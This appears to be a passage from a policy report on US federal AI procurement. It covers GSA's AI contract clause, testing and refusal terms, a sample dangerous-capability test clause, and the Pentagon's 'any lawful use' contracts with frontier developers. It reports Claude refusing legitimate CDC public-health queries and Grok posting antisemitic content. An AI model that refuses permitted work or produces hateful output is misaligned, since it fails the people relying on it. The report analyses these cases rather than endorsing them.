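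| Notice of more bias or weaker guardrails | Within 7 days of identifying the change | 7 days, with leeway for unplanned changes and security emergencies | Within 7 days |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Use of government data | No training of models, no use in business decisions | Ban kept, with protection for the contractor's own material | Hosting and support firms may have the access they need to perform the contract |
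| Refusals | None based on the company's discretionary policies | Ban dropped | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflict with the seller's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

The March draft was the most aggressive of the three. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", which echoed the Pentagon's demand, and it barred all foreign AI components. It also required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to satisfy a regulatory framework other than the US federal government's. Companies objected to the draft's breadth, the licence, the ban on foreign components and GSA's informal way of making the rule. GSA extended the comment period and then rewrote the text.

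In June GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes of the particular contract and to the product's commercially available features. Contractors now had to "maximize" their use of American models, but could include incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components, if these posed no risk of foreign control. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the softer approach to foreign ownership, but still wanted a clearer scope and a phased start. BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to clarify which AI technologies the clause covered and to align it with existing security authorisations such as FedRAMP. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

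Many of the objections raised that summer were about who would have to comply. The March draft had made the prime contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The June revision replaced this with four supply-chain roles, each with its own duties. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that a contractor would still be vouching for AI companies that had no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a government contract.

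GSA made a concession in October when it removed the four roles. Subcontractors now take on the clause's duties only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, when its external affairs chief wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This approach suits a clause about protecting data, but it suits one about dangerous models less well, because a developer can build a model without handling the customer's data.

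OpenAI's October deal with GSA includes GSA's AI clause, so at least one frontier developer found it tolerable.

### Testing, change notices and access to the next model

The right to test is potentially the strongest safety tool in the clause. The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It tests the system with the same settings and filters its own staff use, so a contractor can't pass by submitting a better version. The March draft also let the government keep its tests secret. Secrecy stops a developer from training a model to pass a particular test, but it also makes it harder for the developer to know what to fix. As a compromise, the June revision required GSA, if it wanted to penalise a contractor for bias, to reveal enough for the contractor to understand the finding and respond.

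The clause does not require the government to run any tests, and it sets no safety standard for models. An agency that finds a problem can stop using the model. The earlier drafts allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with performance issues, whereas the October text lets the government suspend use at any time. Under a pay-per-use contract, the seller would lose revenue from the first day of a suspension.

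The duty to report changes comes closer to protecting existing mitigations. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, and must describe the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and the harms it found. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the problem. Agencies may therefore learn of a change after their staff have been using the altered model for weeks. The contractor doesn't have to reverse the change, but a developer has some reason to keep a safeguard if it knows it will have to explain to its customers in writing why it weakened it.

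When a contractor replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The March and October texts give the same periods. An agency can use that time to ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. The requirement delays only the withdrawal of the old model, so the developer can still release the new one to other customers immediately.

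If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An agency using that model through an integrator would have had at most 61 days to test a replacement and switch to it, and a few days fewer if the integrator took the full five business days to pass on the news.

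The clause does require contractors to add one thing, logs for systems that act in several steps. Contractors must supply a summary of the recorded actions, the choice of model at each stage and the sources consulted, along with an audit trail for administrators. If the product lacks a required function when the government awards the contract, the contractor must make its best effort to develop it and offer an interim substitute. Such logs help an agency notice when an AI agent has done something it shouldn't have, but GSA's clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

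### Whether the neutrality rules changed any models

The "unbiased AI" order is the clearest attempt so far to change how models behave by refusing to buy those that don't comply. It had the President's support, an OMB memo and a contract clause. If government buying power can change how a model behaves, there should be some sign of it in this case.

The wording became stricter and then looser again. In March, contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, one of which named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. In June, GSA removed that example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. It also listed ways bias could enter a model, including training data, fine-tuning and system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before the user's question). By October, the list of principles was gone. Contractors must now use reasonable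 efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and indicates uncertainty.

The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" when Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, asked for her reaction to the changes. She thought they showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement had been, both technically and contractually. Judging whether a summary of the abortion debate is neutral is much harder than checking whether a model gives the right date for a battle, and it is harder still for a company to promise that all of its model's answers will be neutral.

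Civil liberties groups were relieved but wary. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she wanted the government to test for bias, but she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and said people could interpret it very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the remaining language to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less room than before. Their worry is reasonable, because an agency that can suspend a product at any time doesn't need to prove bias before putting pressure on the seller.

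The financial penalty is small. Under the March draft, a contractor terminated for breaching the neutrality principles would have owed the government's reasonable costs of removing the system. The draft attached no such liability to a failed safety test. The October text caps removal costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. For an agency that bought a year of ChatGPT for $1, the cap would be 25 cents. On a $10 million order it would be $2.5 million, which is significant for a small integrator but not for OpenAI.

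Two developers published bias tests between the order and the OMB memo. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to politically charged. The test checked for problems such as the model stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. In November Anthropic published a test that gives a model paired requests from opposing political positions and compares how well it handles each. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness, against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5, and released the test for others to use.

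The order may well have led companies to publish more such results, or to publish them earlier, since those that sell to the government had an obvious reason to do so just then. But it had little effect on the models themselves, and there is no good evidence that it made a frontier developer retrain one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two weeks after the order, so it must have done nearly all the training beforehand. Anthropic said it had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. Both companies also have millions of private users across the political spectrum who dislike being lectured.

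A safety rule might work somewhat better than the neutrality rule, because developers and officials can agree more easily on whether a model has explained how to culture a pathogen than on whether it is ideological. The neutrality rule is still a discouraging precedent, because a determined administration began by requiring developers to follow named principles and ended up requiring only reasonable efforts and requesting documents.

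### Refusals and the Centers for Disease Control

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Facts about a pathogen that help people contain an outbreak can also help someone start one. A developer trying to keep its model from helping with biological weapons will therefore probably block some harmless questions too, and CDC staff have more reason than almost anyone to ask them.

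To the government, a model that refuses an agency's requests looks like a defective product. The agency has paid for the tool, and a private company's policy interferes with work that Congress assigned to the agency's employees. Staff who hit a refusal during an outbreak lose time and can't easily appeal. Developers can answer that the safeguard exists for good reason and that a model usually can't tell who is typing. That answer is weaker for a government account, where the agency has already checked the user's identity and the developer knows who the customer is.

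Under the March draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or the developer's discretionary policies. The draft also stated that nobody had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training.

It is hard to see how a developer could have complied with both sentences. Some refusals come from filters outside the model that check prompts and answers, and a developer can switch these off for one customer. Others come from the model's training, and the developer can't reliably remove those without more training. The March wording would have solved the CDC's problem if a filter caused the refusals, but if training caused them, the contractor would have been in breach with no reliable fix, except perhaps a new system prompt. The same draft required contractors to report any weakening of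 safety guardrails, so a developer that removed a filter to satisfy one paragraph might have had to report the removal under another.

Under GSA's March draft, an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the paragraph on refusals for a particular order, but not the paragraph on neutrality. The CDC, for example, could have kept the developer's filters if it wanted them. The June revision removed both this option and the ban on refusals.

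Dropping the ban on refusals gave developers back most of their control. Under the June wording, the government's licence covered a model's commercially available features, so if the commercial product declines certain questions, the agency has bought a product that declines them. The clause still prevails over any usage policy that conflicts with it, but without the ban it has no term on refusals that a usage policy could conflict with.

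An exemption for verified staff would suit both sides better than a general ban on refusals. The developer could loosen its filters on named subjects for named CDC teams, log their queries, and leave the public version unchanged. Anthropic has already made a similar adjustment in Claude Gov, which it says refuses less often with classified material. An exemption would remove a safeguard only for a small group who pose little risk, and the developer would still set the limits.

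### A clause for a dangerous-capability test

None of the three versions required a contractor to test a model for dangerous capabilities before delivery and fix what it found. An agency that wanted this could write something like the following:

> Before supplying a new major version of the model, the contractor must test whether it gives detailed help with making a biological weapon, using 1,000 requests agreed with the agency. If the model helps with more than 1% of them, the contractor must add a safeguard and repeat the test before delivery. The delivered version may refuse no more than 2% of 1,000 ordinary public health questions. The contractor must give the agency the full results of every test.

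Suppose the new model helps with 120 of the 1,000 dangerous requests. The developer adds a filter and repeats the test, and the model now helps with 3. But the filter also blocks 60 of the ordinary questions, three times the permitted number, so the CDC would have the same problem it had in 2025. The developer narrows the filter until the model passes both tests. Without the limit on refusals, the easiest way to comply would be to supply a model that refuses to discuss disease at all.

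The size of the test matters as much as the pass mark. With 3 failures in 1,000 requests, the true rate is probably between 0.1% and 0.9% (a 95% confidence interval), which is below the limit. A test of 200 requests would prove much less, because a model that helps with exactly 1% of dangerous requests would get through it without a single failure about 13% of the time (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13).

Even a good test result doesn't make the model safe against someone persistent. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success and attempts are independent, a person who tries 200 times has a 45% chance of getting an answer at least once. Real attackers also choose their wording to get past a filter, and the agreed test requests may not resemble what they would try. The parties would have to argue about how much risk is acceptable, and the developer would have the advantage because it knows its model far better.

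The agency would then need some way to check the results. GSA's existing right to test covers the system that government users already have, so a test before delivery needs a separate provision for early access. The agency also needs people who can write and grade questions about biological weapons, and few civilian agencies have them. It could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to do this work. The draft clause asks for full results rather than a certification that the model is safe, because the GSAR restricts the certifications that the agency may demand from contractors.

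When an agency buys from a reseller, the developer doesn't sign the contract, so the clause has to bind it some other way. GSA's October rules for passing duties down the supply chain wouldn't do this reliably, because they define a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data. A developer whose model runs entirely on a cloud provider's machines may fall outside that definition. A clause about dangerous capabilities would therefore have to name the developer directly, the approach GSA abandoned after companies complained.

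If the new model fails, the agency can decline it and keep using the old one until it is retired. A developer might give 61 days' notice of retirement, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If testing takes 30 days and the fix and second test take another 40, the agency will have neither the old model nor an approved new one on day 62, and it will be under heavy pressure to waive the clause. A careful drafter would therefore require the developer to keep the old model running for government users until the new one passes. The agency's other remedies, such as ending the contract, depend on the general law of government contracts.

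These terms apply only to delivery to the agency. The developer could sell the untested version to the public while the government waits, just as private customers got Anthropic's newest tools before Claude for Government users did. It could also fix the problem with a filter that runs only on the government's service. If it retrained the model instead, the public might get the safer version too, because keeping two sets of weights costs money, but the clause wouldn't require retraining, which is the more expensive repair.

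A clause that only bars delivery to the CDC until the model passes testing would do almost nothing to stop people from using the model to make a biological weapon, because most of those who might try don't work at the CDC and would use the public version. To reach them, the clause would have to bar the developer from releasing the model to anyone until it passed. The developer would then lose private sales during the delay, and a single agency's order is unlikely to make up for them.

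## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and how developers responded

The best evidence of how government business shapes frontier developers comes from the "any lawful use" contract term. It removes mitigations by letting the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The Pentagon first asked Anthropic for this term in September 2025. By May 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google had each accepted some version of it, and Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contracts after refusing.

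### Military policies before the demand

Developers had been loosening their rules on military work for two years by then. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity tools, but it still prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons or hurt people.

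Google changed its position more slowly. In 2018 its engineers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google left the project and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It withdrew the pledge in February 2025, when its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

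Anthropic announced in June 2024 that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to them. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

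The Pentagon is not known to have used threats to obtain any of these changes. The prospect of government business probably contributed, since a company can't sell to the military while banning military use. But OpenAI changed its policy 17 months before its first Pentagon award, and sincere worry about China's progress in AI would have led all three companies to make similar changes. By making them, the companies had already given the Pentagon most of what it wanted.

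### Hegseth's memo of January 2026

The demand first came up in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. Hegseth made it general policy on 9 January 2026 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He told the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

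Normally both the law and the developer's usage policy limit what a customer may do with a model. Under "any lawful use", only the law does, and some of the most important rules for military AI are the Pentagon's own. No statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires designers to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite this directive to permit more uses without renegotiating with the developer.

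Most of the rest of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". This rule penalizes a developer that releases a model publicly and then spends two months testing the military version, but not one that delays the model for everyone. Hegseth also set up a board that could waive any requirement not written into statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. With those priorities, the Pentagon is unlikely to use its buying power to ask for more safeguards.

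### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon argues that authority over military decisions belongs to publicly accountable officials. Voters choose the President, the Senate confirms the Secretary, and both answer for what the military does, while a software company's chief executive answers to investors. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon.

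Officials also objected on practical grounds, telling Axios that the military could not argue over individual uses with a supplier before or after the fact (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed such an arrangement in December 2025, under which the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would reasonably see it as a requirement to ask permission. The Pentagon also claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about Claude's use in the raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, which Anthropic denied.

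Amodei gave separate reasons for the two limits when he refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He objected to mass surveillance because the law lags behind the technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he explained that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and combining millions by hand would require too many analysts to be practical. A capable model could combine them automatically into a detailed picture of anyone's life, possibly without breaking any law.

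Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted. A person familiar with the negotiations asked Axios whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour would be worth taking. If a weapon made 10,000 decisions a day, an error that rare would occur about every 100 days, and it could be harmless or could make the weapon fire on an airliner.

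The Pentagon's case against usage limits is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. It tests models itself before using them in operations, and it knows more than Anthropic about the consequences of an error in combat. It could also decide that a faulty defence against a drone swarm is better than none. The limit on surveillance protects citizens from the government, so the government's judgement is a weaker safeguard there.

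The argument from democracy is also incomplete, because Congress is elected too. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) found that lawmakers were far from passing any limits on military AI that April. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" to give a person approving an AI weapon's action time to think. If Congress passed such a rule, every "any lawful use" contract would automatically exclude uses that broke it, because they would no longer be lawful. Until then, the executive branch largely sets the limits on its own use of military AI.

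Anthropic responded to the charge of seeking a veto by saying that it had ruled out two broad kinds of use and wanted no part in operational decisions. Amodei repeated this on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). The distinction is sound in principle but harder to keep in practice, because somebody has to decide whether a given operation counts as mass surveillance.

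### What Anthropic conceded

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Anthropic agreed to drop all the remaining restrictions in its Pentagon policy except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In an email on 15 January, Amodei said the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise.

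Anthropic was still refusing the demand when Hegseth's deadline passed on 27 February. The government moved to exclude the company, but talks continued. On 4 March, a day after the date on the formal exclusion papers, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The same day, the press published an internal memo in which Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater". Amodei apologised for the memo's tone the next day and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover, but no agreement followed.

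Anthropic could not enforce the limits it was defending. Claude Gov had a safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. A written prohibition still matters because government lawyers read contracts and employees can report breaches, but it protects people only if the customer is broadly willing to follow it.

### xAI and OpenAI sign in February

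xAI put up no visible resistance. An official told Axios in mid-February that one developer was already "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and a second source identified it as xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) confirmed a signed agreement on 23 February through a defence official. xAI did not comment, and its terms are known only from such press reports. Its owner, Elon Musk, had mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" over their approach to safety, so the company probably gave up nothing it wanted to keep.

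OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the contract, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

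The published wording is narrower than those red lines. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI replies that the contract fixes today's laws and policies in place, so a later change would not loosen the restriction. The excerpt dates the weapons directive to January 2023 but attaches no date to the phrase about human control, so a court could read that phrase as referring either to today's rules or to whatever rules are in force later.

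The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics noticed that data bought from brokers might not count as private, the same gap that worried Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published additional language under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon said it understood this ban to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. OpenAI would need a new agreement to serve the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA.

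This restriction probably goes beyond existing law, since the government may lawfully buy such data. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow the military to collect information about Americans while looking for something else. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether the contracts allowed such incidental surveillance.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the contract's wording. It runs the models in the cloud with its own filters, which it can update and over which it has "full discretion". Safety researchers with security clearances work on the project alongside its engineers. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not permit. That rules out the most obvious design, but a weapon with a reliable data link might take instructions from a model running elsewhere.

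OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's original contract. The claim has some merit, because OpenAI can observe and block misuse, whereas Anthropic had clear prohibitions but no way to check compliance. But OpenAI's filters protect against autonomous weapons or surveillance only if the company is willing to use them against a customer that says its request is lawful. It is unclear from the excerpts what would happen in that situation.

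The Pentagon wanted fewer refusals as well as fewer contractual limits. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's tool. Axios had reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use. OpenAI says it was and remains unwilling to remove key technical safeguards. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI let the model discuss military subjects but kept separate filters for the uses it prohibits.

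### Google's agreement and the deals of 1 May

Google amended a contract in late April 2026 to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It has not published the contract. The details come from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. Reuters said it could not verify the report.

According to that report, both sides agreed that Gemini is not meant for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. It must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, so it has less control than OpenAI does. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* thought the safety provisions were unenforceable. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the contract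 for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

The reported wording is also ambiguous, because "without appropriate human oversight" might apply only to autonomous weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as somebody supervised it.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms. Michael said the Pentagon had learned that relying on one partner was "irresponsible", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). He said it had sought suppliers of both open and proprietary models.

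Fewer than eight developers gave way to the demand. Of the eight companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply the cloud services on which the military runs models, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model of its own. A usage policy matters less for open models, which a customer can download and run itself, because the developer can't see what the customer does or switch the model off.

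Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of these contracts beyond the "lawful" standard. She requested the full text and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic.

| Company | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Who controls the safeguards | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
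| Anthropic (no deal) | All lawful uses except two | Both uses prohibited | Anthropic has no access after deployment | Court records |
| xAI, February | All lawful use | None reported | Not reported | Press reports |
| OpenAI, February and March | All lawful purposes | Weapons limit depends on law and policy; no intentional domestic surveillance | OpenAI | Excerpts on OpenAI's website |
| Google, April | Any lawful government purpose | Neither use intended without human oversight | Google, with changes at the government's request | Press reports |
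| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, May | Lawful operational use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Pentagon press release |

### Pressure from staff and the public

After OpenAI's deal, users quickly moved to Claude, which overtook ChatGPT as the top app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman took questions on X and received thousands. In a message to staff on 2 March, he said OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published the stronger surveillance language the same day.

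Three days of criticism led to a new safeguard in a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon could accept it without giving up much, since it said it had no intention of spying on Americans. One official told Axios that the change proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". That may be true, but a supplier had obtained in writing something close to one of the two limits Anthropic wanted.

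Google's staff had less success. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter against the classified deal, according to *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations*. They argued that refusing all classified work was the only way to ensure Google had no part in serious harm. Memorandum's *Google's Pentagon Pact & The End Of Big Tech Neutrality* reports that Google signed about a day later.

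The 2018 protest over Maven, which several thousand employees joined, had ended a Pentagon contract. The number of signatures may explain part of the difference in outcome. Google had also dropped its weapons pledge by 2026, so protesters could no longer hold it to a published promise. Staying in would have made Google unusual among its peers in 2018, but by April 2026 two direct competitors had already signed. Google also emphasized that it was joining other companies, saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

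### Money, competition, politics or conviction?

Revenue alone does not explain the agreements well. The Pentagon awards were tiny compared with these companies' sales, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon offered much more money for accepting the new term. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Google also gave up possible military revenue in February when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The public record does not rule out that the developers hoped for much larger military budgets later.

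Competition and the threat against Anthropic fit the timing better. On 23 February, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal" on classified work. They had one four days later. In between, Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, which meant that the only frontier developer on classified networks might soon lose its place there. If OpenAI waited, a rival could take that place instead. OpenAI had also seen how the Pentagon treated a supplier that refused its terms. The Pentagon was in a hurry too, and had approached OpenAI with "a new sense of urgency".

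Officials encouraged the other developers to learn from the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. One acknowledged to Axios that it was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. Each new agreement then made the next refusal matter less to the Pentagon. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

OpenAI gave a different account of its motives, saying that it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready and that it signed partly to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the exclusion of Anthropic. These statements serve OpenAI's interests, but a company that only wanted Anthropic's business would not have asked for Anthropic to get equal terms. Most likely, OpenAI wanted an agreement of this kind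 anyway, and the ultimatum made it sign within days, on wording it soon had to fix.

Political favour is harder to separate from competition. In his leaked memo, Amodei said that the government disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported President Trump and had favoured AI regulation. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had refused a reasonable discussion because of "personal vendettas". The strongest evidence for favouritism is that the Pentagon gave OpenAI a written limit on domestic surveillance within days of cutting off Anthropic for insisting on one. However, OpenAI had first accepted "all lawful purposes" and then negotiated limits within that standard, while Anthropic wanted two exceptions to it. That difference could have mattered more than the practical effect to officials who cared about the principle. The district court found in August that the government had retaliated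 against Anthropic for its criticism. In a separate case in September, an appeals court found that the Pentagon had instead been motivated by a contract term it considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Conviction mattered most for xAI and Anthropic. xAI agreed before the threats against Anthropic came to a head, and its founder already disliked safety restrictions, so there is little reason to credit the Pentagon's leverage for its decision. Anthropic kept its two limits through the ultimatum, the exclusion and the eight agreements of May. OpenAI and Google were in between. Their executives shared some of Amodei's worries, according to Axios, and both companies said publicly that they opposed AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But they accepted weaker contractual protection for those positions than Anthropic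 would, probably because of competition.

The Pentagon therefore got most of what it wanted from the undecided companies and found a replacement for the one that refused. On 11 September, more than six months after Hegseth's deadline, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

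## Stopping work, ending contracts, and suspending or debarring a company

When the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, it went beyond several milder remedies that federal agencies routinely use. Most of these are available to the contracting officer, the official who can sign, change and end an agency's contracts. An officer who is unhappy with a model can buy less of it, pause the work, demand a fix or end the contract. A different official can suspend or debar the company, which excludes it from new contracts across the executive branch. The milder remedies are quick and easy to use but put little of a frontier developer's revenue at risk. Suspension and debarment put more at risk but require evidence and a formal procedure.

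### Six ways to stop buying

The table lists the ordinary remedies from mildest to most severe, as they usually work under a procurement contract.

| Remedy | Who decides | How fast | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing no more orders | The agency using the product | Immediately | Nothing beyond any guaranteed minimum |
| Letting an option lapse | Contracting officer | At the end of the current period | Nothing |
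| Stop-work order | Contracting officer | Immediately, for up to 90 days | Possible compensation if work resumes |
| Notice to cure a breach | Contracting officer | Usually at least 10 days for the fix | Staff time |
| Termination for convenience | Contracting officer | On the date in the notice | Payment for work done and reasonable costs of stopping |
| Termination for default | Contracting officer | Usually after a cure notice | Nothing for undelivered work, but a risk of litigation |

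An option gives the government the right, but not the duty, to extend a contract or buy more on terms already agreed. In the 2025 Pentagon awards, officials could withhold the uncommitted $198 million from a developer by not exercising the option, without terminating the award. But the timing is inflexible. An officer who discovers a dangerous fault in the second month of a one-year period can't wait ten months for the option date.

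A stop-work order takes effect immediately. The standard clause lets an officer halt all or part of the work for 90 days, or longer if the company agrees. Before that period ends, the officer must either let the work resume or terminate it, and a company that resumes can ask for more time or money because of the interruption. A stop-work order suits an agency that has found a fault and needs time to work out how serious it is. The standard terms for commercial products don't include a stop-work clause, but GSA's AI clause similarly lets the government suspend the use of language models at any time.

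Of the ordinary remedies, a cure notice is the best suited to getting a developer to adopt a mitigation. The contracting officer tells the company what it has failed to do and usually gives it at least ten days to fix it. A developer could add a filter or restore a missing log in ten days, but it couldn't retrain a model. The officer also has to identify a breach. If a developer's model helps someone make a biological weapon but the contract has no term on such weapons, the officer may have no breach to cite.

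An agency can terminate a contract for convenience even if the company has done nothing wrong. Suppose an agency agrees to pay $10 million for a year's use of a model and ends the contract after six months. The developer gets about $5 million for the service it has provided, plus the reasonable costs of stopping early, but not the profit it expected from the other six months. Courts rarely intervene unless the company can prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion.

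Termination for default, which commercial contracts call termination for cause, is harsher. If a replacement for those last six months costs $7 million instead of $5 million, the agency can try to recover the extra $2 million from the developer. The default also goes on a record that other agencies check before awarding contracts. But the company can sue, and if the court finds no default, it normally treats the termination as one for convenience, and the government has to pay the company. An officer with a doubtful case therefore has good reason to terminate for convenience from the start.

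In June 2026, the government proposed changing the deadlines for companies to claim their costs after a contract termination, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process*.

The Pentagon's awards to frontier developers lack many of these provisions because they are other transaction agreements. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a final rule on exclusions, confirms that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not cover such agreements. The two sides write their own terms for pausing and ending work, and a developer may also negotiate a right to leave. Ending one of the 2025 agreements early would have cost the Pentagon little, but an official who wanted to force a fix could use only the remedies in that agreement.

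If an agency pays per use with no minimum, the right to terminate the contract adds very little leverage, because the agency can already stop ordering. It can also cut its use by half and promise to restore it once the company fixes the problem, which is hard to do with a fixed subscription.

### What federal buyers did about Grok

xAI's Grok gave agencies two occasions to use these remedies. In July 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and removed the instructions it held responsible. About a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced its award to xAI.

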